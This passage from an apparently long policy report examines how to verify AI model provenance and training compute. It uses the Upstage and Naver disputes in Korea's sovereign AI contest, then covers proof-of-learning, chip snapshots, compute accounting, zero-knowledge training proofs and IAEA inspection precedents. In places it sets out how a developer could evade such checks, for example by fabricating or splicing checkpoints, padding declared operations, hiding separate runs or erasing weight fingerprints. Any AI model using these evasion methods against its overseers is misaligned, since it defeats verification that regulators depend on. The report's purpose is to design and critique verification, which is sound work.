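A correlation near zero does not prove that Solar is independent either. INTELLECT-3 is an easy case, because fine-tuning changed fewer than a tenth of the LayerNorm values in most of its layers. A model trained on trillions more tokens might keep much less of its parent's pattern.

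A deliberate copier could also erase the pattern with almost no effort by reordering the 4,096 channels. They could instead multiply the factors into the weight matrices that follow and reset every factor to 1. Sionic AI accepts that the question can't be answered from LayerNorm alone and recommends methods that examine more of the model.

Solar has two sets of LayerNorm factors in each of its 48 layers, which make up about 393,000 of its 102.6 billion weights, or 0.0004 per cent. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, cited this percentage in the company's defence. Digital Today reports that he took it to show that the other 99.9996 per cent was completely different from other models. That does not follow, because the LayerNorm comparison did not cover the other weights. KoreaTechDesk made a bigger mistake by reporting 0.0004 per cent as the share of Solar's parameters that matched GLM's.

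Anyone with the two model files could have run a better test, such as the channel-matching method that Zhang used on Pangu and Qwen. That method was applicable because both models have 4,096 channels and, according to Kim, their vocabularies share about 80,000 tokens. By Zhang's formula, a score above roughly 245 out of 4,096 would have been evidence of a relationship. Another option was the independence test that Zhu and colleagues designed for reordered models.

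Ko deleted his original report and made a weaker claim, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*. He said that the two models' token tables had virtually the same distribution because Upstage had used most of GLM's training code. Kim replied that major developers do not publish their training code, so Upstage could not have reused it. The *Solar Open Technical Report* says that Upstage built its code on TorchTitan, a public training framework, and kept its arrangement of experts close to the designs of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The similar arrangement would explain some structural resemblance without any copied weights.

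### How strong Upstage's records are

Upstage held a public session in Seoul on 2 January, the day after the accusation. About 70 people from industry and government attended, and the livestream peaked at about 2,000 viewers. Kim showed training logs and checkpoints, which he compared to a parent's diary of raising a child. The loss started high and fell gradually, while scores on MMLU rose.

Ko apologised on 3 January. He said he had gone public before finishing internal and outside checks because the model was a matter of national interest. The science minister, Baek Kyunghoon, wrote that Upstage had presented evidence based on data and that experts had questioned it, as The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports.

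As in the Pangu case, logs are weaker evidence than checkpoints, because anyone can draw a plausible loss curve, while a forged checkpoint has to be a working model of the right quality for its stage of training. Upstage had only a day to prepare, which makes a forgery in response to Ko's post very unlikely. The short notice doesn't rule out a forgery planned in advance, because a company that intended from the start to pass off GLM as its own would have had months to prepare.

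The biggest weakness is that Upstage itself had kept and selected the records the audience saw. The accounts of the session by Digital Today, The Asia Business Daily and KoreaTechDesk don't mention any outside party that had held the records since training, taken the checkpoints away to test them, or repeated any of the training.

Outsiders may also have had evidence of how Solar was trained. Kim said that Upstage trained Solar on chips obtained through the government project, and whoever leased them out presumably knows how many there were and when they were in use. As with Pangu, such records could show that a run was much too short, but not that a full-length run started from copied weights. The firm Lablup may have evidence about later Solar models, because it helps keep Upstage's servers running when some of them fail. Upstage now has 120 servers, up from 60, according to the same ZDNet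 Korea interview that describes Lablup's work (Kim Mi-jeong, 2026).

A proper examination would have required little computing. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report*, most training steps processed about 55 million tokens, and Upstage spread each copy of the model over ten servers with eight chips each. At the declared speed, one step would have taken those ten servers about a minute and a half. An auditor could therefore have repeated 100 of the roughly 360,000 steps in under three hours and checked whether the resulting weights matched the recorded ones. The earliest steps would have been the most informative to repeat.

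Upstage filtered its data while loading it, with stricter thresholds in later phases, so the auditor would need a record of those filters as well as the usual checkpoints, data and training settings. If Upstage had handed everything over only after the accusation, the auditor would still have to trust that it had not prepared a false set earlier. A cryptographic commitment lodged during training would have removed much of that doubt.

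### Naver Cloud's borrowed encoder

Naver (2025) announced two models under the programme on 29 December, including a reasoning model called HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think. This model interprets images using a vision encoder, a separate network that converts them into numbers the language model can process. The encoder's weights came from Alibaba. Jie, reporting for The Investor, identifies the source as Qwen 2.5-VL 32B. Digital Today's "Qwen 2.4" is probably a mistake.

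The ministry eliminated Naver Cloud on 15 January. The second vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, explained that Naver had openly stated in its technical report that it used an existing model's weights unchanged for its video and audio encoders, according to the briefing transcript in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026). Naver had passed the benchmark evaluation. The ministry did not publish Naver's overall score, only LG AI Research's winning 90.2 and the five-team average of 79.7.

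Copying is easiest to detect when the copied weights stay frozen. If Naver left the encoder unchanged, each of its weights should equal the corresponding weight in Alibaba's, apart from any rounding from file conversion. Raw cosine and correlation would then both be about 1, and neither needs a carefully chosen baseline. However, the ministry based its decision on Naver's own declaration, not on such a comparison.

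Naver argued that it had encoders of its own and that the borrowed one was a small part of the model. The borrowed encoder probably was small by parameter count. An encoder of 637 million parameters, the size of one that Naver built later, would make up about 2 per cent of a 32-billion-parameter model. But parameter share is a poor measure of dependence, since a model that processes images through an encoder can't process them without it.

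The ministry objected that someone else had done the training. Bizhankook's *'White Apron' Naver Eliminated, the Decisive Factors in the National Representative AI* reports that Ryu compared using existing weights to "free-riding" on someone else's learning. Upstage's next model also started with some trained weights, but Upstage says it had trained them itself. According to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, Upstage copied a similar share, 2.3 per cent of the parameters, from Solar Open 100B, and it remained in the contest after publishing the model in July 2026.

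Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, told Digital Today that the ministry should reconsider the rule. Lee argued that the right and ability to modify and run a model are what matter for national independence, and that a suitable licence can provide both. Seong-yeop Lee of Korea University thought the elimination was predictable because the government wants these models for national infrastructure, but said the government may need to define independence more concretely.

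### Who had to show compliance

The ministry put the burden of proof on the entrants. According to The Asia Business Daily, Ryu said that a team using open source must be able to show that it had completely cleared the weights and retrained the model on data it had obtained itself. Naver had not asked beforehand whether the encoder was acceptable. It sent an explanation after the controversy began, but the ministry disregarded it as too late. The eliminated teams then had ten days to object.

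It makes sense to put the burden on the developer, because only the developer has the early checkpoints, but in practice the burden was fairly light. Asked whether the other teams had faced the same standard, Ryu said the ministry had checked their technical reports and confirmed that they designed and trained their own models. KoreaTechDesk had reported that Upstage's model would undergo additional verification, but Ryu did not mention any repeated training steps or records held by an outside party. He said that experts had criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom credited the work they drew on, and regarded this as an ethical shortcoming that did not affect whether they passed.

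Naver was eliminated largely because its technical report was candid. A team that had borrowed an encoder without disclosing it could have passed a check of reports alone, though outsiders can expose an undisclosed copy by comparing published weights. Such comparisons can mislead when they lack controls, as the Upstage affair showed. Ko's claim would have failed at once if he had first tested an unrelated model such as Phi.

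The ministry also left some doubt about what counts as a violation. It stressed that Naver had used the encoder without updating its weights, and promised that future scores would depend on how much training a team did itself. But KoreaTechDesk describes a stricter standard, under which any reused pre-trained weights disqualify a model. If further training earns partial credit, teams have a reason to retrain borrowed weights for a while, which would also make the copying harder to detect.

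### Learning from other models without copying them

The rule, as the ministry explained it, concerns weights, so it does not rule out distillation, including training on the synthetic text in Solar's pre-training data. For mid-training, Upstage also used Solar Pro 2 and open models to generate several solutions to each hard problem, and trained Solar on the results.

GLM-4.5-Air had a small part in Solar's training. The *Solar Open Technical Report* says that Upstage collected answers from five model set-ups, two of which were GLM-4.5-Air with and without step-by-step reasoning. Upstage used about 140,000 questions and answers to train a classifier that judges how difficult a question is, then used the classifier to help select Solar's training data. This use of GLM-4.5-Air, which Upstage disclosed, is very different from copying the model's weights.

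### After the first round

NC AI also went out in January, for missing the benchmark threshold. According to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match... Concerns over falling behind global models* (2026), the ministry recruited Motif as a replacement, but Motif did not get past the second round in August 2026. The three original survivors went on to a third. Naver Cloud did not reapply. In September it beat a group led by SK Telecom to win a separate government project to build a cybersecurity model, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026).

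Naver has also replaced the vision encoder over which it lost its place in the contest. Naver's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (June 2026) introduced a 637-million-parameter vision encoder that the company says it trained from fully random weights on about 30 billion image–text samples in Korean and English. Naver used it in a new 4-billion-parameter model, along with its own audio encoder. An outsider with the weights of both the new vision encoder and Qwen's could test whether Naver's descends from Qwen's. A negative result would rule out only Qwen's encoder as the parent, and outsiders would still have to take Naver's word that training started from random weights unless the company kept the first checkpoints.

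## Records committed during training

Upstage could show early checkpoints, but nobody outside the company could confirm when it had made them. Several research groups propose that developers register a fingerprint of each important record during training. A verifier can then test the records by repeating small parts of the run, which is far easier than working backwards from the finished weights.

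### Hashing, lodging and repeating

The fingerprint comes from a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. A developer that lodges the string with an outsider has therefore committed to the file without revealing it. For a training run, the procedure is roughly as follows:

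1. Before training, the developer hashes the data, the settings and the random seed, and lodges the hashes with a regulator or in a dated public register.
2. During training, it saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and lodges a hash of each one, along with a record of the batches used since the last.
3. Once it holds the hashes, the Verifier picks some segments at random. A segment is the training between two neighbouring checkpoints.
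4. The developer hands over the checkpoints and data for those segments. The Verifier confirms that they match the hashes, repeats the training from the first checkpoint of each segment and compares the result with the second.

The stored checkpoints, settings and data order make up a training transcript. The developer should commit to the transcript before learning which segments the Verifier will check, because otherwise it could invent all the others. Anyone could recover a record as short as a 32-bit seed by hashing all 4.3 billion possible values and seeing which one matches the committed hash, so the developer should add a long secret number to the seed before hashing it.

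If a share f of the segments is false, and repeating a false segment always exposes it, then n random checks find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of segments are false, 60 random checks have a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent, chance of finding at least one of them, regardless of the length of the run. Reaching the same chance takes 299 checks if 1 per cent of segments are false, and about 3,000 if 0.1 per cent are.

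Checking sixty segments covers 6 per cent of a run divided into 1,000, but only 0.6 per cent of a run divided into 10,000. Finer division therefore reduces the computation needed for checking but increases the storage needed for checkpoints. The weights of a 405-billion-parameter model take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so 10,000 checkpoints would fill 8.1 petabytes. Repeating a segment exactly also requires the optimiser's running averages, which take up more space still.

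Random checks are unlikely to catch a single false segment in a training history. If a developer joins the first half of one genuine run to the second half of another, every segment except the join will repeat correctly, and checking 60 of 1,000 segments has only a 6 per cent chance of including the join.

### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme of this kind for ownership disputes. If someone steals a model and claims to have trained it, the real developer can produce the intermediate checkpoints, which the thief presumably lacks. The developer encrypts its records so that only the Verifier can read them, signs them and publishes them with a timestamp. It also publishes hashes of the training data, so it can keep the data private until the Verifier asks for particular batches.

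In each pass over the data, the Verifier repeats the segments in which the weights changed most, since a fabricated history is likely to contain unusually large jumps. It also checks the run's starting point. If the developer claims to have started from random weights, the Verifier uses a statistical test to compare them with the distribution they were supposedly drawn from. If the run started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof, as does any model before it. Without these checks, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were random ones that happened to work well.

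Jia and colleagues call this a chain of trust. It would have provided the evidence missing from the Pangu dispute, and the compute of its links would add up to the lineage compute. However, each added link makes an honest developer less likely to pass. If each proof has a 98 per cent chance of passing, a model with three ancestors needs four proofs and passes all of them 92 per cent of the time. Few existing models have such records, so a developer that starts from someone else's published weights usually could not complete the chain.

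Other researchers later showed that the original scheme could accept false proofs. It was also designed to stop cheats who want to use less compute than honest training requires, but a government may face a Prover willing to use more.

### Snapshots taken by the chips

Shavit proposed in 2023 that the chips used for training should produce some of the evidence. At random moments, a chip's built-in control software would pause its work, copy the part of the model's weights held in its memory and store a hash of the copy. Inspectors would later collect hashes from a random sample of chips. For each hash, the Prover would have to supply a training transcript that leads to the hashed weights.

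The number of chips an inspector must check depends on how many hold incriminating evidence. In one of Shavit's examples, a Prover owns 100,000 chips, training runs are limited to about 10²⁵ FLOP, and each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average. A snapshot taken before the run passes the limit is not evidence of a violation, since the Prover could have stopped there. The calculation therefore covers runs that reach at least twice the limit. If the second 10²⁵ FLOP takes 30 days, it requires about 3,800 chips running at full speed, and 95 per cent of them save at least one snapshot in that time. About 3.6 per cent of the Prover's chips then hold evidence, so inspecting 63 at random gives a 90 per cent chance of finding some.

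Shavit puts the total for this case at 771 inspections a year. With a limit of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the total falls to 60, because a larger run leaves evidence on more chips. Monitoring ten million faster chips worldwide for runs of around 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232,000 inspections a year. Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors could do this, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency employed to inspect nuclear sites in 2021.

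The scheme needs chips whose control software the owner can't secretly replace. By 2023, companies had bought hundreds of thousands of chips without the necessary security features. The software also has no simple way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit accepts that some chips would have to be exempt until someone solves this problem.

### Proof-of-training-data

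Later in 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud set a harder goal in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. The Prover has to show which data produced the weights, and verification must catch a false account even if the Prover used more compute to create it than the original run took. Their design adds two main defences to proof-of-learning.

The first defence limits the Prover's choice of seed. The seed is a hash of the whole dataset combined with a 32-bit number, which the Prover can vary to run several experiments. Changing one bit of one document therefore changes the initial weights and the order of the data. This prevents the Prover from picking a convenient substitute for each batch, which the forging methods described earlier require.

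The second defence is a cheap test that the Verifier can apply to every segment. Choi and colleagues found that language models briefly memorise the text they have just trained on. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they measure memorisation as

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d

A model's memorisation of a piece of data is usually highest at the first checkpoint after it trains on that data, then fades. A Verifier can therefore check that each checkpoint shows fresh memorisation of the data the Prover says the model had just trained on. The check needs only a small sample of the data, and the Verifier doesn't have to repeat any training.

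The team tested the idea on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens with 18 checkpoints after the start. They also examined published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters, where the effect was clearer in the larger models. They then simulated several kinds of false transcript on GPT-2:

| False claim | Simulation | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
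| Two runs presented as one | Switched to another run after the ninth checkpoint | A jump in the weights, and no memory of data from before the switch |
| Invented checkpoints | Mixed two checkpoints in varying proportions | No fresh memorisation, although the loss looked normal |
| Data listed but not used | Skipped 5, 50 or 95 per cent of a segment | Too many examples that the model had not memorised |
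| Data used but not listed | Added 50 per cent more of the same kind of text, or 5 per cent more from GitHub | Unusually large changes in the weights |

The test for skipped data compares each segment with held-out text that the model never trained on. By definition, 10 per cent of the held-out examples fall in the bottom tenth of the held-out scores. If the Prover skipped half of a segment, that half should score like held-out text, so at least about 5 per cent of the whole segment would fall in the same range. Conversely, if 5 per cent of a segment falls in that range, the Prover skipped at most about half of it (5 divided by 10). Computed from 1 per cent of the data, this estimate consistently distinguished complete segments from those missing as little as 5 per cent. Some genuine training examples also score low, so a high estimate does not prove cheating, but the Verifier can use it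 to choose which segments to repeat.

Added data is harder to find, because the Verifier can't test for memorisation of text it has never seen. The size of the weight changes revealed the additions in the table, but Choi and colleagues concede that a modest addition to a few segments would go undetected. The method therefore can't yet detect copyright violations or the small amounts of data needed to plant a hidden behaviour. A Prover might also disguise large changes by secretly lowering the learning rate temporarily.

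The team estimates that the new tests use 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training, assuming that running a model takes a third as much compute as training it. Repeating suspicious segments takes additional compute. The seed defence doesn't work for reinforcement learning because the model generates its own data during training, so nobody can hash the data in advance. This gap is growing because developers such as DeepSeek and Upstage now rely heavily on reinforcement learning after pre-training.

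### What a commitment proves

A commitment proves only that a record existed on a certain date and has not changed since. In Upstage's case, commitments made during training would have ruled out a forgery made after the accusation, but not one planned from the start. Invented checkpoints would still match their hashes, and detecting them would require repeating segments of training or running tests like those of Choi and colleagues.

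A Prover will find it harder to lie about training if it commits to its data and settings beforehand. Shavit points out that at that stage the Prover doesn't know what weights the run will produce or when the chips will take snapshots, so it can't work out a false history that leads to those weights. It also doesn't know which tests the Verifier will use, and the Verifier can keep some of them secret. However, a Prover might commit to several histories and later reveal only the most convenient one, so the Verifier should ask it to account for every commitment.

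Even a true and complete transcript covers only one run. A company could fully document a run of 10²⁴ FLOP while secretly doing another of 10²⁶ FLOP. Shavit acknowledges that publishing hashed transcripts would not prove that a company had trained no other models. The final weights cannot set an upper limit on compute for the same reason, and ruling out hidden runs requires evidence about the chips.

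### Compute accounting

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual approach. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the Verifier checks the entries, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how this might work.

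Baker and colleagues describe three ways to compare declared work with actual chip use. The simplest uses only the declared operations and the number of hours the chips were active:

explained chip-hours = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × best plausible utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. The Verifier has to assume that the Prover's utilisation is high, because otherwise an efficient Prover could finish its declared work early and use the remaining time for secret work.

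Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, or 24 million chip-hours. Each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40 per cent of it, so the company truthfully declares 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the Verifier assumes the chips could have achieved 50 per cent, the declared work accounts for only 19.2 million chip-hours. The company can't prove that it didn't use the other 4.8 million for a secret run of 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the European threshold.

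Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier could narrow this gap by modelling the workload more precisely or helping the company reach the assumed efficiency. But utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the work and the hardware. They conclude that monitoring chips from outside is best suited to rules under which a relatively small amount of undeclared computing would not matter much.

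### Repeated operations and inflated declarations

Another approach is to estimate the total number of operations from the chips' power use, but chips often do the same calculation twice. During training, a chip can save memory by discarding the intermediate results of a prediction and recomputing them when it calculates the weight changes. Recomputing all of them adds two operations per parameter per token, so the chip does eight instead of the six in the 6ND rule.

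If the Verifier does not allow for recomputation, an honest developer appears to have done a third more work than it declared. If the Verifier allows for eight operations, a developer that stores its intermediate results instead of recomputing them can use a quarter of the permitted total for something else. Baker and colleagues would cap the ratio of actual to declared operations. The strictest version would ban recomputation, which would make training considerably less efficient.

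The third method compares each workload's physical signature, such as its pattern of power use, with the one the Verifier expects. A Prover might be able to imitate that signature in fewer chip-hours, and nobody yet knows how hard this would be.

All three methods give a cheating Prover a reason to exaggerate its declared work, because invented operations help to hide secret ones. It might claim to have run the same job more often than it did, or submit code full of useless operations that its chips never carried out. Baker and colleagues propose searching for duplicate jobs and analysing the code, but they consider useless operations the hardest of these tricks to counter.

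They also propose checking whether the performance of successive checkpoints follows a scaling law. If a model performs much worse than its declared compute predicts, the Prover may have padded the declaration. If it performs much better, the Prover may have left out some of the training. The check has to be loose because a formula fitted to one dataset can fail badly on another, as the attempt to estimate Solar's training data showed, and Baker and colleagues warn that such trends are imprecise. A Verifier with the whole transcript can do this check better than one with only the final weights, because it can fit the curve to the Prover's own earlier checkpoints.

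Compute accounting and transcripts support each other. Rerunning segments of a transcript confirms that the declared operations took place, and accounting for the chips limits how much compute a Prover could have used to make a false transcript. But the accounts cover only data centres that the Verifier knows about. To rule out hidden ones, Baker and colleagues would track chips from manufacture to destruction. Scher and Thiergart say that even sites with about 5,000 chips may need monitoring, because several could be used together for one large run.

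### Checking that chips only run finished models

In 2026, Reuter and colleagues proposed a way to check data centres that are supposed to run models but not train them. The operator commits to a frozen set of weights and the code that runs them. Every output must be reproducible from this frozen copy with only a little additional data and compute.

A million tokens of input take up about 2 megabytes, so training on a trillion tokens would require about 2 terabytes of data, far above any limit the Verifier would set. The operator could try to divide the training into small pieces, but each step needs the updated weights and optimiser state from the step before. For a model with trillions of parameters, these could take up 10 to 20 terabytes, and the frozen copy doesn't contain them.

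Permitted and forbidden work differ so much that fairly crude measurements might be enough to tell them apart, although a Prover could narrow the gap by compressing the updates. The method would also reduce the number of chips that need full accounts. It can't verify a declared training run, because training is meant to change the weights.

### Making training repeatable

Repeating segments is simpler if the same calculation always gives exactly the same result, but rounding errors normally prevent this. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang report in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026) that forcing exact repeatability slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight Nvidia chips by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent.

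The slowdown could be much greater for larger models. Developers often split each layer of a large model across several chips, which have to combine their results constantly. The existing settings for exact repeatability reduce the speed of this communication by 64 to 89 per cent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think that specially written software could avoid most of the loss. Exact repeatability at scale has some precedent. Baker and colleagues note that Google trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic systems, using its own chips.

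To repeat segments, the Verifier also needs access to data and weights that the developer wants to keep secret. Shavit proposes using a small computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The Prover would load its records there, and the Verifier would learn only whether they passed. Building such a cluster is difficult when the two sides are rival states that distrust each other's chips.

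### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could avoid the need for a trusted cluster. With this cryptographic method, the Prover shows that a calculation on secret inputs gave a certain result, without revealing the inputs. But producing these proofs takes a lot of computing. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, one earlier system takes up to 15 minutes to prove a single prediction pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. They also cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving training takes about 500,000 times as much computing as the training itself. At that rate, proving a 60-day run on the same chips would take about 82,000 years.

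Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove only small, randomly chosen parts of the run:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, the dataset and the initial weights.
2. At every step, its chips hash several intermediate results in each layer. Devices on the network cables separately hash the messages between machines, so the developer can't commit to calculations that never happened.
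3. The auditor picks a step to check. The developer repeats it from stored weights and produces a zero-knowledge proof that sampled operations match all the earlier hashes.

The records' hashes form the bottom level of a Merkle tree. Each hash above them is computed from two hashes in the level below, up to a single hash at the top, which the developer publishes. The developer can later show that a particular record belongs to the tree by revealing one hash per level, or about 20 for a million records.

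The team estimates that the scheme would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, or $2 million to $10 million on a budget of $100 million. Exact repeatability accounts for most of this, and the hashing for 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. The team describes its estimate as about five orders of magnitude below the earlier one, but the two measure different things, because the new one covers only the extra work during training, not the cost of producing the proofs. It also extrapolates from tests on a far smaller model and assumes that the developers don't split layers across chips in the way that causes the large slowdown.

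The design covers only the pre-training of dense models. It would not yet work for mixtures of experts such as Solar Open 100B and Pangu Pro MoE, for reinforcement learning, or for runs spread over several data centres. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, until mid-2029. They think verification hardware built into new chips would take six to ten years.

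Other methods could be used sooner. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews feasible with little preparation, though they don't know how well these would work against a state that chooses loyal staff and tells each of them very little. Scher and Thiergart conclude that most of the verification methods they reviewed need years of research, but physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology. A developer could start hashing its checkpoints today, and the hashes would become more useful as methods for testing the records improve.

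### Whether total compute is worth verifying

Some designers of verification systems object that total FLOP is too coarse to build a system around. Two runs can use the same amount of compute, with one producing a harmless translation model and the other a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks. Each year, better methods also reduce the compute needed for a given capability. On this view, states would want to know what individual jobs did and which data they used, and they could learn little about either from even a perfectly verified total.

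Scher and Thiergart would prefer rules that require developers to show a system is safe before building it, but they consider the science of AI safety too undeveloped to specify such rules. They use training compute instead because it is sometimes a reasonable proxy for risk and existing laws already refer to it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a FLOP limit may miss the harm it is meant to prevent, and suggest cautious limits that regulators revise as they learn more.

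A stronger reply is that the same records support much more specific rules. A verified transcript contains the data, the settings and the model, so the Verifier can search the data for forbidden material or test the model for dangerous abilities. Counting the operations then takes little extra work. The Verifier needs that count even if no rule mentions FLOP, because it checks for runs missing from the records by comparing the total declared work with what the chips could have done.

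## Nuclear production histories in North Korea and South Africa

Baker and colleagues based their verification framework on that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects states' nuclear material. The agency checks whether a state's declaration is correct (the listed material is as described) and complete (the state left nothing out). An AI developer's declaration would be correct if the listed training runs took place as described, and complete if there were no others. In the early 1990s the IAEA had to judge completeness in two countries that had run nuclear plants for years without full inspection. It failed in North Korea and largely succeeded in South Africa.

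### What the samples from North Korea showed

When uranium fuel sits in a reactor, some of it turns into plutonium. A chemical plant can then separate the plutonium from the spent fuel, and each period of this work is called a campaign. In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium in a single campaign in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from a reactor at Yongbyon. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) puts the declared amount at about 100 grams, too little for even a crude bomb.

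IAEA inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste. According to IPPNW (2023), a physicians' group that opposes nuclear weapons, the IAEA concluded from the differing amounts of americium-241 in the samples that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. North Korea denied it.

Americium-241 works as a clock. It forms when plutonium-241 decays, with a half-life of about 14 years. If separation removes all the americium, the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining plutonium-241 atom after t years is

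2^(t/14) − 1

This gives about 5 per cent after one year, 10 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three. Samples from a single campaign should all give the same date. But the formula does not include the amount of plutonium, so a gram and a kilogram separated on the same day give the same result. The americium could show that there had been several campaigns and when they took place, but not how much plutonium they had produced.

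The plutonium and the waste also did not match each other. In a briefing to the UN Security Council (IAEA, 1993), IAEA director general Hans Blix compared them to two gloves from different pairs. Each implied that there was undeclared material of the other kind. A few kilograms of plutonium would be enough for a bomb, but Blix said the analysis could not show whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms.

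The samples therefore contradicted the declaration but did not establish how much plutonium had been produced. They ruled out every history with only one campaign. Many other histories remained possible, some with a militarily trivial amount of extra plutonium and some with enough for a weapon.

### Refused access and the finding of non-compliance

Finding the missing waste offered the best chance of narrowing the range. Blix explained that a few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but that separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. Satellite images showed two likely waste sites at Yongbyon. One was a building that inspectors had visited in September 1992. They thought it had a single storey, but earlier images showed a lower floor that landscaping now hid. At the other site, earth and planted trees covered what looked like a waste store.

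*Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes months of requests for explanations, records and further visits. On 9 February 1993 the agency formally demanded a special inspection of both sites, its first such demand for an undeclared location. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military and objecting to the agency's use of information from another country. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

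On 1 April the IAEA's governing board found North Korea in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement for denying access to the sites and to additional information. It also found that the agency was "not able to verify" that no nuclear material had gone to weapons. The board did not find that North Korea had diverted any particular amount of plutonium or built a bomb.

North Korea soon made its production history harder to reconstruct. In 1994 the IAEA proposed unloading the reactor's fuel in a way that would let inspectors reconstruct the history of the core, according to Fischer (1997) in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*. North Korea instead removed the fuel hastily and in no usable order, which made such an analysis virtually impossible. A deal with the United States later that year froze the nuclear programme but postponed full inspection for at least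 five years. In Fischer's view, the United States had decided to accept uncertainty about past production if future production stopped. A decade after North Korea's 1992 declaration, the agency had still not verified it, according to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General* on North Korea's disabling of its monitoring equipment.

### How inspectors checked South Africa's account

South Africa began enriching uranium in the 1970s and brought some of it to weapons grade. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. South Africa signed a safeguards agreement in September 1991 and declared its inventory the next month. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how a team checked whether that inventory was complete.

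South Africa first offered the operating records of its closed pilot enrichment plant. The team said these were not enough, and then received the accounting records of both enrichment plants, figures for imported material, and the pilot plant's electricity use since 1980. The safeguards agreement required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s. In an oral history from PNNL, a US government laboratory, a speaker recalls that it would have been impossible to assess completeness without these 15 years of records.

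The team checked records at random and looked closely at periods when output had changed. They also visited every site they asked to see, took environmental samples and calculated a balance for each plant:

uranium-235 in = uranium-235 in enriched product + uranium-235 in depleted uranium + losses

Enrichment separates uranium atoms without destroying them, so a gap in the balance could mean either that someone had removed enriched uranium or that someone had measured badly. Plants produce a lot of depleted uranium, which contains little uranium-235. If a plant had 100 tonnes of it and its staff misjudged the uranium-235 content by 0.01 percentage points, the error would be 10 kilograms of uranium-235. South Africa had no formal system for controlling these measurements because the plant's managers thought depleted uranium was worth little. The balances for both plants showed apparent discrepancies,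 but the team reported finding "no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete.

South Africa had not yet admitted that it had built six nuclear weapons. It had taken them apart and returned the last of their uranium to the civilian atomic energy corporation ten days before the safeguards agreement took effect. The inventory could therefore be complete even though South Africa was hiding what it had used the material for. In 1992 the team visited a site at Vastrap, in the Kalahari desert, where it saw a building that the air force was said to use as a store and workshop, and found no evidence of nuclear testing. South Africa's president revealed the weapons programme in March 1993. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes two shafts at Vastrap that South Africa had dug for underground tests and abandoned in 1977.

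A verified total of compute would have the same weakness, because it would not show what the models were for.

### What remained uncertain in South Africa

The inspectors re-examined the pilot plant's discrepancy using many thousands of records, along with technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to the plant. These documents explained much of the gap. The inspectors also compared the plant's declared output of highly enriched uranium with what it could have produced, much as compute accounting compares declared training with what the chips could have done. In 1993 the IAEA stated that it was "reasonable to conclude" that both the balance and the declared output were consistent with the plant's history.

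This falls short of proving that nothing was missing. The discrepancy at the larger plant, which made low-enriched uranium, was still unresolved. Nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into experimental weapons. South Africa had withheld the shipping documents for some imported uranium to protect its suppliers' identities. It had also destroyed most of its classified weapons documents by the day before the president's announcement.

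Doubts about South Africa's arsenal continued after the inspections. *Rightwing goes nuclear* (Taljaard, 1995) reported allegations that the country had made 16 devices, not six, and that right-wing groups had acquired up to ten of them. These were only allegations, but an audit that finds records consistent can't rule out material that was never recorded.

### Estimating plutonium from reactor graphite

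In some reactors, the graphite blocks that slow neutrons hold a physical trace of the reactor's whole output, because they usually stay in place for its lifetime. Gesh (2004), in *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method*, explains that neutrons change the isotopes of impurities in the graphite, and the size of the change is directly related to how much plutonium formed in the fuel.

Boron is a useful impurity because boron-10 readily absorbs neutrons and boron-11 hardly does. In simplified form,

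Φ = ln(R₀/R) / σ

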